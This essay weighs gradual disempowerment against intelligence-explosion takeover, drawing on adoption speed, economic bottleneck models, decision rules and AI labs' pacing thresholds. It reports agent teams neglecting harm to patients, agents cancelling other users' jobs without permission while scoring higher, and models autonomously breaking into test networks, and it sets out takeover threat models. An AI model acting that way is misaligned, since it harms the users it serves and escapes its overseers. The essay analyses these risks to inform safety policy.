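A catastrophe could come gradually, without a sudden improvement in AI, but it may still require AI to become extremely capable. In their account of gradual disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues assume that machines eventually outcompete people in almost every role, including management, art and companionship. This is close to the milestone in the AI Impacts survey, machines that outperform humans at every task. Anyone who expects AI to level off well below human ability should be sceptical about gradual disempowerment as well as superintelligence. If they instead expect AI to surpass people slowly, over 40 years, they should doubt only an intelligence explosion.

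Kasirzadeh's scenario could happen with less capable AI. Much of it depends on propaganda, surveillance and cyberattacks, and AI can already help with all three. She also assumes that automation eliminates 40% of jobs, which would require more capable AI and depend on how quickly employers adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a "normal technology", expect adoption to be slow.

The two accounts of catastrophe therefore share some uncertainty. Evidence that AI will soon do most human work should usually raise a forecaster's estimated probability of both, although faster progress also leaves less time for institutions to decay before something more sudden happens.

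### Experiments with groups of agents

Kasirzadeh only partly answers the objection that nobody could track so many small disruptions and how they add up. She argues that the complexity makes her hypothesis more realistic, and she calls for monitoring and computer simulations. But it is hard to say what would count against the hypothesis, because it is compatible both with quiet decades, when damage may be building up unseen, and with a crisis followed by recovery. Researchers can still test some of its parts, including whether AI agents that behave well alone also behave well together.

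*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers. Every agent in a team ran on the same Claude model, and the researchers tested five models, with about 30 runs for each combination of model and set-up. In one task, the agents wrote a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, but a missed case was fatal. The researchers asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000. No program could meet both targets, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 of the 28 sepsis patients in a test group of 100, which raised the average cost to at least $1,445.

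Teams of the most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, wrote programs that caught fewer sepsis cases than a single agent's programs did. Their detection rate was 59 percentage points lower, which meant about 16 more missed patients in the test group. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for the two weaker models. In a second task, the agents built a program to recommend news articles, and the teams' programs recommended more misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17, so a small gap on one task doesn't guarantee a small gap on another.

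Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, and less likely to fix it when they saw that it would harm patients. When the researchers adjusted for whether agents tested the program, discovered the harm and tried to fix it, 84% of the average gap disappeared. The link was much weaker in the news task. The 84% figure also depends on labels from another Claude model, which knew how each run had ended when it read the transcripts. It had to support its labels with quotations, but knowing the outcome may still have made it more likely to find neglect in runs that ended badly.

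Group chats and mutual reviews didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of the safety of the whole program, with permission to change anyone's code, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start.

The agents in those teams at least had the same assignment. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that each served a different person and had to share something scarce. They built 77 scenarios in four settings and tested up to five models in each. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight budget for AI use that was too small for all their jobs. In another, patients with urgent problems needed appointments at a fully booked clinic, so agents had to move someone else's routine visit. In a third, programmers competed to get their code into a release before a deadline. The table compares a single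 agent that served everyone with teams whose agents could message one another.

| Setting and model | Separate agents | One agent for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Shared budget, Claude Opus 5 | 30% | 64% |
| Shared budget, Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 32% |
| Clinic, Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 85% |
| Clinic, GPT-5.6-sol | 57% | 93% |
| Software release, Claude Opus 5 | 81% | 92% |

The budget and release figures are shares of the best possible result. The clinic figures are success rates in the harder cases, where information about a patient arrived over several calls.

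Larger groups had particular trouble with the shared budget. When the number of agents rose from 4 to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or cut back other people's jobs without permission, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs without it, so an evaluator who looked only at the total score would have missed the harm to particular users.

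In the clinic, letting agents message one another sometimes made results worse. Opus 5 teams succeeded in about 70% of cases with messaging and 81% without it. Simple instructions to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from relatives and book before the call ended prevented most of the failures. They raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 71% to 95% across all the clinic scenarios, above the single agent's 84%.

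Both experiments support the claim that a group of AI agents can do harm that its members would have avoided if acting alone. They are much weaker evidence about existential catastrophe. The runs were short, and the researchers designed the tasks to create conflicts and didn't test whether the damage would build up over years or whether a society could repair it. Srinivasan and colleagues used only Claude models, and Paliskara and colleagues didn't check their AI judges' labels for consent and fabrication against human judgments. Neither experiment gives a value for m in the cascade model, because neither measured how often a failure in one group causes a failure in another.

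The remedies may also be harder to use outside the laboratory. A company can put one agent in charge of its team, but nobody can appoint a safety lead for the world economy, because the agents belong to rival companies and governments. A single AI system that coordinated everyone might avoid many of these failures, but it would also have the kind of widespread control that makes the decisive hypothesis frightening.

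## Would rapid progress in AI laboratories change the world as rapidly?

METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before, but hospitals, banks and power companies may take years to use what Anthropic builds. The delay matters to both accounts of catastrophe, because institutions can't come to depend on AI they haven't adopted, and a superintelligence would find it easier to take over a world that AI already ran.

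### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that there would be a long delay between advances in AI laboratories and their effects on the world. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously while people stayed in control of them. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explained that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

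The essay distinguishes between inventing a method, building products with it, and deciding to use those products. In Narayanan's slides for the World Bank about the essay, the method is the large language model, the product is an AI code editor, and the early adopters are individuals who make simple apps with it. Society adapts last, perhaps by giving everyone software tailored to them.

Faster research may do little to shorten the time between starting work on an invention and its widespread use, because product development and adoption have their own limits. Suppose a new diagnostic method takes one year to invent, two years to become a reliable product and seven years to reach most hospitals. If automated research cut the first stage to a month, the whole process would still take just over nine years instead of ten.

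Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delays in safety-critical work, where they think adoption trails technical ability by decades. Before adopting AI, a hospital has to satisfy regulators, change its procedures and convince its staff. Good test results don't remove these obstacles, because a model can pass a medical exam and still be of little use with a real patient with incomplete records.

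The American company Epic sells hospitals a tool that predicts sepsis. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* describes a study in which the tool performed poorly, which supports the claim that useful medical AI is hard to build. But hospitals don't always wait until a product is safe before they adopt it. About 170 hospitals and care providers had introduced the tool since 2017, without Food and Drug Administration review or a formal system to monitor it across sites.

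Electricity and water companies may also be adopting AI without delay. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) concludes that AI is rapidly becoming part of the core operations of American critical infrastructure, and that operators are adopting it faster than they can guard against the risks.

If adoption is slow, a sudden catastrophe is harder to imagine. A power company that takes ten years to let AI run its grid has that time to notice dangerous mistakes AI makes in smaller jobs, and an AI doesn't get control of the grid just by becoming more intelligent. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of a fast take-off and consider the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent. They expect people and organisations to keep most of the control, and a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI.

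This argument assumes that AI gets power mostly because people decide to give it some. It also describes what Narayanan and Kapoor see as the median outcome, and they didn't try to attach probabilities. Someone could agree with them about the median and still think there is a 5% chance of something much faster, so the essay is less informative about the risk of catastrophe than about the most likely future.

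### The position in November 2026

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they still think that how fast society changes will depend more on the speed of human and organisational change than on AI's abilities.

Kapoor and colleagues complain that most people take only half of the problem seriously. Many AI chief executives assume that superintelligence will remove every obstacle. Some of the industry's strongest critics assume the same, so they concentrate on slowing AI down. Other people treat today's professions and regulations as fixed and try to make the technology fit them. As an example, Kapoor and colleagues cite resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers.

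In medicine, for example, AI may discover drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues go further than many sceptics by asking whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing and how regulators would have to change. This is sensible, but it makes the delay less reassuring as a protection against catastrophe, because AI will spread faster if governments and companies succeed in removing the bottlenecks.

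Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" in automated research between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents wrote. The researchers plan to repeat the tests with newer models, and will need to do so often because the models are changing quickly. If the gap persists, AI's narrow capabilities could advance far beyond its broad ones, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest.

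### Why economists expect bottlenecks

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by thinking about production. He points out that a desktop computer now gives its user 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones calls the tasks that slow down the rest "weak links".

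Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, put this into a model. In its simplest form, total output Y depends on the output of each task, Y₁, Y₂ and so on:

Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set below 1 so that every task is essential. If every task except one had infinite output, total output would equal the output of the remaining task.

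With σ at one half, the formula becomes:

Y = 1 ÷ (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + …)

Suppose AI provides unlimited amounts of some tasks while the others stay as they are. The effect depends on how much of the economy those tasks account for:

| Share of the economy that becomes unlimited | Total output compared with before |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 85% | 6.7 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

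Jones says in the slides of a talk with the same title that infinite software would make Americans only 2% richer, because software is about 2% of the American economy. He also says that making 17 out of 20 links infinitely strong can have modest effects. If the links are equally important, that is the 85% row in the table, where output rises nearly sevenfold. That increase is modest compared with infinity, but it would be the largest economic change in living memory if it happened within a few years. Workers whose tasks were automated could also move to the remaining tasks and raise output further.

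Jones gives two good historical examples of AI progress changing the world slowly. In 2016, Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because they do more than read scans. Self-driving cars are only now spreading, more than 20 years after a famous 2005 race for driverless vehicles.

Jones and Tonetti simulated two futures. If AI continues the past pattern of automation, American growth rises from about 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and output in 2040 is about 4% higher than it would otherwise have been. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) contrasts this 4% with the expectations of AI researchers. If the whole economy instead automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth explodes and incomes become infinite around 2060, but only once AI has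 taken over the last "weak links", the tasks that limit total output.

The results are preliminary, and the historical data behind them are less solid than the mathematics. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to estimate which tasks machines had taken over in each year, a step they call "heroic". A blogger replied in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) that growth would be at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, because automation will come earlier than he assumes. Both sides can accept the formula and still disagree about how soon AI will be able to do the last few tasks. Evidence from past machines can't settle this, because none of them could learn a new job as a person does.

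### What companies have noticed so far

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 companies in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Of these companies, 69% used AI. Yet more than 90% of the executives said AI had not affected employment at their company over the past three years, and 89% said it had not affected productivity, measured as sales per employee. The executives themselves used AI for only an hour and a half a week on average.

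They expected AI to have slightly larger effects over the next three years. On average, they predicted that it would raise productivity by 1.4% and cut jobs by 0.7%. American executives expected a productivity gain of 2.25%.

Other surveys give similar results. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that 95.7% of the businesses in a US Census Bureau survey saw no change in employment from AI over six months, and the rest were split almost evenly between increases and cuts. The Census Bureau counted only about 18% of businesses as users of AI in late 2025. The gap between this figure and 69% probably reflects differences in who responded and how the questions were asked. Yotzov and colleagues note that recent estimates of adoption differ by more than a factor of ten. Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026) describes companies' use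 of AI as "wide but shallow".

These surveys are good evidence that the chatbots of 2023 to 2025 did not transform most businesses. They are weaker evidence about agents that can work alone for a day, because few companies had them when the executives answered. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Federal Reserve economists (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), used somewhat later data, with most of the analysis dating from June 2026. It also found only small effects on jobs and productivity. It found that most companies used AI lightly or not at all, but that adoption was growing rapidly.

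The executives' predictions deserve less weight than their reports about their own companies, which they know better than anyone else does. They have no special knowledge of what AI will be able to do in 2028. If they assumed that AI would stay much the same, we can learn little from their prediction of 1.4% about what would happen if it changed a lot.

### Harm that needs no adoption

A company that wants to benefit from AI usually has to get many tasks right, while an attacker may need to damage only one. Jones therefore thinks weak links may delay AI's benefits but bring its dangers sooner. Suppose the economy in the formula above consists of 20 equally important tasks. Output rises by about 5% if AI provides an unlimited amount of one task, but falls by 31% if an attack cuts one task to a tenth of its normal level.

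Cyberattacks are the clearest case, because the victim doesn't have to use AI. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December, two OpenAI models could break into the hardest network it had built. They succeeded without human help in every completed run, and found routes the Institute had not planted. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

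The result shows how much a dangerous ability can grow in eight months, a period in which an ordinary business might still be choosing an AI product. But we can't conclude from it that a criminal could use the public version to break into a real company, because the Institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

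AI companies also adopt their own products much faster than anyone else. Their employees understand the technology, already work on computers, and can use a new model before the public has heard of it. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code. An intelligence explosion would begin in these companies, so a survey of hotels, factories and shops is weak evidence about whether one is coming.

AI could also shorten the delay elsewhere. A business that bought its first computers had to retrain its staff and reorganise its records. A sufficiently capable AI agent could use the software the staff already use, write any program needed to connect old systems, and teach people to work with it. New companies could build their whole business around AI and take customers from older ones. Yotzov and colleagues found that younger companies were already more likely to use AI.

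Some delays would remain. An agent might take only an hour to write an application to open a power station, but it couldn't make officials approve it or neighbours accept it. Cunningham and colleagues think that politics and regulation could slow the use of AI substantially even if a self-sustaining acceleration begins. Adoption may therefore take months in software and accounting but many years in medicine, so a single figure for the speed of adoption would be little use for predicting a catastrophe.

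### Do the two accounts compete or combine?

Singularity-driven risk and complex risk could both be high, or both low, but slow adoption affects them differently.

A superintelligence that appeared next year could run few factories, weapons or government offices without people. It would have to hack, bribe or persuade its way to power, which would give people more chances to stop it. Slow adoption is therefore a reason to lower the probability of a sudden takeover, though by how much depends on what an AI could achieve through hacking alone.

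Slow adoption is a much weaker reason to expect people to avoid gradual disempowerment, which could take decades anyway. If ministries handed their work to AI over 40 years instead of ten, citizens would have longer to notice that they were losing control, but they could still be unable to take it back. Jones similarly says that an economic change can be just as large if it takes 30 years instead of five.

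Fast progress in the laboratories can make complex risk worse, because institutions have less time to adapt. Suppose each new generation of AI finds security flaws that earlier generations missed, and a hospital needs six months to fix the ones in its network. If a new generation arrives every 18 months, the hospital is exposed for a third of the time. If progress becomes three times as fast, a new generation arrives every six months and the hospital is always exposed.

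In this example, slow adoption is part of the danger. The hospital could use AI to find and repair its weaknesses, but it has to test and install the defence, while an attacker can start at once. Narayanan and Kapoor may be right that most organisations change slowly, and METR may be right that the leading companies are speeding up. If both are right, attackers will gain new abilities much faster than the people who have to defend against them.

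Complex failures could also make a sudden takeover easier. Governments dealing with blackouts and bank failures have less time to inspect AI companies, and a country that relies on AI to keep its hospitals and power stations running can't easily switch it off. A catastrophe might then begin with years of growing dependence and end with one system seizing control, in which case both accounts would be partly right.

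### Observations that would favour each account

The case for singularity-driven risk would strengthen if AI research kept accelerating at a company whose staff and computing power had stopped growing. It would also strengthen if experts began to accept papers from AI agents that had chosen their own research questions, since open-ended work would then seem less likely to remain a bottleneck. A third sign would be one company pulling further ahead of its rivals month after month, despite leaks and copying. If AI systems broke into networks with alert security teams, that would suggest a superintelligence could get power without waiting for anyone to adopt it.

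Complex risk would look more serious if failures increasingly spread from one part of society to another. For example, an error in a widely used model might stop card payments, then food deliveries, then hospital supplies, and each year's incidents might take longer to repair. The risk would also look more serious if a power company tried to operate for a day without AI and couldn't, or if a government voted to remove AI from a ministry and had to give up, because people would have lost some of their ability to correct mistakes. These observations would matter even if progress in the laboratories had levelled off.

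Some results would raise or lower both risks. If the executives reported at the end of 2028 that AI had raised productivity by 14% instead of the 1.4% they predicted, slow adoption would no longer seem likely to delay either kind of catastrophe much. If the gain were close to 1.4% even though AI companies had automated most of their own research, Kapoor and colleagues would have been right that adoption limits how fast AI changes the world, and institutions would probably have more time to prepare for everything except attacks that don't depend on adoption.

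## How can people act on a risk they cannot measure?

Many of these observations may not come for years, but governments and companies have to make decisions before then. They face what researchers call deep uncertainty, in which people can't agree on the probabilities or on which model to use to estimate them. They can still choose using one of several decision rules, some of which rely on probabilities much less than others.

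### When a rough number is enough

The most familiar rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value. To calculate an option's expected value, a government multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results.

This often takes only a rough probability. Suppose a safety measure costs C and removes a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that would cause a loss of L. If the probability of the catastrophe is p, the measure avoids an expected loss of 0.1 × p × L, so it is worth its cost if:

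p > 10 × C ÷ L

Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of $1,000 trillion, which is eight or nine years of the world's economic output, and a measure would cut its probability by a tenth. If the measure costs $100 billion, it is worthwhile when the probability of catastrophe is above 0.1%. Someone who puts the risk at 0.4%, close to the superforecasters' median in the 2022 tournament, should support it, and so should someone who puts the risk at 20%. If the measure costs $10 trillion, the threshold rises to 10%. The two people now disagree, and the right choice depends on a probability that nobody can measure.

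| Probability of catastrophe | Expected loss avoided | Net gain if the measure costs $100 billion | Net gain if it costs $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $10 billion | −$90 billion | −$9.99 trillion |
| 0.4% | $400 billion | $300 billion | −$9.6 trillion |
| 10% | $10 trillion | $9.9 trillion | 0 |
| 20% | $20 trillion | $19.9 trillion | $10 trillion |

An official who finds 0.4% and 20% equally credible would use the average, 10.2%, and approve the expensive measure. If the official gave the higher figure a 48% chance of being right instead of 50%, the average would be 9.8% and the official would reject the measure.

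The threshold also depends on how well the measure works. If the $100 billion measure removes only a hundredth of the risk, the threshold rises from 0.1% to 1%, and the two people disagree about the cheap measure too. A measure might also increase the risk, for instance by moving research to less careful companies. If it has a 60% chance of removing a tenth of the risk and a 40% chance of adding a tenth, it removes 2% of the risk on average, and the threshold is 0.5%. So it can be more useful to study what a measure would do than to argue about p.

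The main weakness of the rule is that a huge loss can make almost any cost seem justified, even when the probability is tiny. Some people make L this large by counting everyone who might ever live as part of the loss from extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal hell outweighs everything else. They add that a 1% chance of losing billions of lives would seem to justify drastic steps such as stopping AI development, even if the 1% was a guess. This is a good objection to the $10 trillion measure, but a much weaker one to the $100 billion measure, which passes the rule even with the superforecasters' low estimate.

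Officials may also misjudge what a probability means. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom), or estimated probability of AI catastrophe, was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone a techno-optimist only if their estimate were about a thousand times lower.

### Preparing for the worst case or for many cases

A precautionary rule doesn't require probabilities. For each option, a government identifies the worst outcome it can't rule out, then chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If continuing to develop AI might cause extinction, and stopping would at worst delay new medicines and economic growth, then under this rule the government should stop.

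This rule is weak because stopping may also have a terrible worst case. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a halt partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Someone else might imagine a pandemic that only AI-designed drugs could have stopped. If both options could end in extinction, the rule doesn't favour either. People can avoid this by leaving out implausible disasters, but deciding which ones are implausible means judging probabilities again.

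People can also choose measures that do reasonably well across a wide range of estimates. In the table, the $100 billion measure loses at most $90 billion and could gain trillions, so it is a good choice for a government that can't decide whether the risk is 0.01% or 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend a stricter test, under which policies should do more good than harm even if the risk from AI is negligible. Better computer security in hospitals might pass, because it also protects patients' records from ordinary criminals.

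However, measures that suit everyone may be too weak. If the risk really is 20%, the $100 billion measure would be worth paying for, but it would reduce the risk only to 18%.

### Waiting for a trigger

People can also agree in advance what to do if a particular event occurs. A town might decide to evacuate when its river reaches four metres. The mayor doesn't need to know the probability of a flood this year, and residents can discuss the plan before anyone is in a hurry.

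A useful indicator of risk has to measure the right thing, which is often difficult with AI. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a Metaculus forecast that gave a 96% probability of machines matching human intelligence before 2040. The organisers defined a match by results in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little for policy, because exam results don't even show whether AI can replace workers.

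A trigger can also come too late. Suppose AI progress doubles in speed today, the change takes six months to show up in benchmark scores, and a company then needs nine months to build better safeguards. When the safeguards are ready 15 months from now, AI will have advanced as much as it would have in two and a half years at the old pace.

A company can act earlier if it accepts some false alarms. If acting too late would do nine times as much harm as acting needlessly, it should act once it sees more than a 10% chance that it has crossed the threshold. The company must still estimate a probability subjectively, but for a much nearer event than extinction, and later evidence will usually show whether the alarm was justified.

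### Which measures suit which danger?

People who mainly fear an intelligence explosion will want to slow the feedback loop and stop any one project from escaping control, through limits on automated AI research, strong protection against theft of models and methods, and an agreed pace for the leading companies. If they mainly fear complex risk instead, they will want many organisations to watch for failures, backup systems that work without AI, and institutions that can correct their own mistakes.

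| Measure | If the main danger is an explosion | If the main danger is complex |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on automated AI research | Very useful, because developers get more time to test each system | Less useful, because institutions can still come to depend on existing AI |
| Protection against theft of AI models | Very useful, because a thief can't race ahead with a careful company's work | Useful, because fewer attackers get powerful tools |
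| Outside evaluators and incident reports | Useful for noticing acceleration and dangerous behaviour | Useful if they also cover banks, hospitals and groups of AI agents |
| Regular practice at running services without AI | Useful, because people can switch off a dangerous system | Very useful, because failures spread less and are easier to repair |
| Licences for only a few AI companies | Possibly useful, because governments have fewer projects to watch | Possibly harmful, because power and dependence become more concentrated |

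Protection against theft, outside evaluation, incident reporting and practice working without AI are good candidates for early action because they help whether the risk is complex or depends on an intelligence explosion, but their details would differ. For example, an evaluator needs access to a company's research data to detect an explosion, while detecting complex risk takes many evaluators who can see how failures pass between organisations.

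Licences are harder to judge. If they allowed only three companies to train the most advanced models, inspection would be easier. But a flaw in one model could then affect a third of the world's hospitals, and whoever controlled the licences would gain enormous power. Hinton and others warned in September 2026 that an intelligence explosion could also concentrate power.

Two people with the same p(doom) can therefore reasonably disagree about licences. Suppose licences would cut the risk from an intelligence explosion by a third but raise the risk from complex failures by half. Someone who attributes 6 percentage points of risk to an explosion and 2 to complex failures would expect licences to lower the total from 8% to 7%. A colleague who attributes 2 points to an explosion and 6 to complex failures would expect them to raise the total to more than 10%.

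Public release of powerful models raises a similar conflict. Once anyone can download a model, nobody can recall it or limit its use, but more people can study its flaws, and users depend less on a few companies. Narayanan and Kapoor use limits on such releases as an example of a policy that burdens some groups more than others. A government would be asking companies that benefit from open models to give them up because of a danger it couldn't demonstrate.

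### Anthropic's threshold for faster progress

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for automated research. One of the two ways Anthropic can reach it is by having models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five.

The other is "dramatic acceleration", which means that Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double their earlier pace. It compares the new pace with both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must also plausibly have caused much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

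In Anthropic's example of doubling the pace of AI progress, three times as much computing power and three times better algorithms produce a ninefold gain in a normal year. Doubling that pace means making two years of progress in one, which is an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily be enough to double the pace.

Crossing the threshold doesn't require Anthropic to stop training models. It plans to do ambitious security research, keep records of all critical AI development, and use AI to search those records for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also plans to test its models systematically for dangerous tendencies and have at least one outside expert review its reports on this work.

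Anthropic thinks each leading AI developer should make a strong case that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves, and that neither thieves backed by a powerful state nor the developer's own chief executive could use them to cause one. But it says it can't commit to meeting this standard alone.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that under the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability. Anthropic substantially changed the policy in February 2026, arguing that if one company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This concern is reasonable, but the change weakens the trigger for pausing most when competition is fiercest, which is also when companies are most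 tempted to cut corners.

In March 2025, Anthropic had a separate first threshold for AI that could fully automate entry-level research work. The July 2026 policy has no equivalent, although Anthropic notes that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible.

### Had Anthropic crossed it?

In its November 2026 review, METR concluded that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk but might already have crossed this threshold. These conclusions are compatible because an early warning should come before the risk is high. The threshold concerns how quickly the models were helping to produce more capable ones, rather than the harm they could do themselves.

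People disagreed about whether Anthropic had reached the threshold, even though it was a number. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed it by July. Cotra concluded that it had after reading METR's separate assessment of Anthropic's progress up to October. The benchmark data couldn't settle the disagreement because METR's confidence interval included values well below and well above two.

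Anthropic then changed its position. On November 9, it wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. Zinner reports that the next day, in an amended prospectus for its share offering, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

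Anthropic has a good reason to count expectations. According to Zinner, it had admitted a week earlier that in the past it had noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. Benchmark scores reveal faster research only once the research has produced better models. A forecast gives people more time to act but is harder to check. Anthropic's forecasts for future models were among the evidence it removed from METR's published assessment, so readers can't judge whether the alarm went off too early or too late.

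### The proposals to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called on companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In his November essay, he argues that the probability of disaster depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it, and that the right choices could make it very small. He therefore rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds.

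People can change the probability, but they still need some idea of how much each choice would change it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work will be enough. If making superintelligence safe requires a discovery that nobody has made, a company could follow every procedure and still fail.

Amodei proposes a law with five elements:

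- developers must assess the risks of their models
- developers must have their models tested and audited
- outside evaluators get access like that of employees
- a speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement
- governments and industry pace the development of the most advanced AI

He wants American states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

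Anthropic has also voluntarily delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and as an experiment it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes AI more capable. Such a wait would take up about 15% of the time between models if a company produced one every three months, and nearly half if it produced one every month. A fixed wait therefore slows a feedback loop more as the loop speeds up, which is useful against an intelligence explosion. But one company's wait doesn't slow its rivals, and the company can still use its older models for the research during the wait.

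In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and that companies would have to show that their safeguards work before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. This concern applies with or without an intelligence explosion, because people could also gradually lose control of institutions whose decisions they no longer understood.

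A limit on AI models needs a unit, and *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Pachocki proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Lower perplexity means better predictions. For example, a model that always gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and raising that chance to one in five lowers the perplexity to 5.

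Perplexity is precise, and companies could compare their models on the same text. But reinforcement learning and better tools can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company could therefore stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous. Perplexity also doesn't reflect how many copies of a model are running, although thousands of copies can do far more research or damage than one.

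People also disagree about who should set the limits. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's first essay, Karpf (2026) questions whether the AI industry should regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A slowdown that kept every company in its current position would benefit the leader. OpenAI describes competition as a protection against concentrated power, so companies that agreed on a common pace would need to do so without agreeing to keep newcomers out. Independent regulators would gain less from a particular limit, but they would need access to the data that companies most want to keep secret.

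These triggers and limits would mostly miss complex risk. Anthropic would track the speed of AI progress and OpenAI the ability of individual models, but a country could become unable to run its hospitals without AI while every AI company stayed within its limits. A trigger for this danger would have to measure dependence on AI. For example, a regulator could require power companies to run the grid without AI for one day a year. Any company that failed would be barred from automating more work until it passed. The public could see the result without learning any company's secrets. Several industries would sometimes have to take the test on the same day, because a power company might manage without its own AI but fail if its suppliers and telephone network had also lost theirs.
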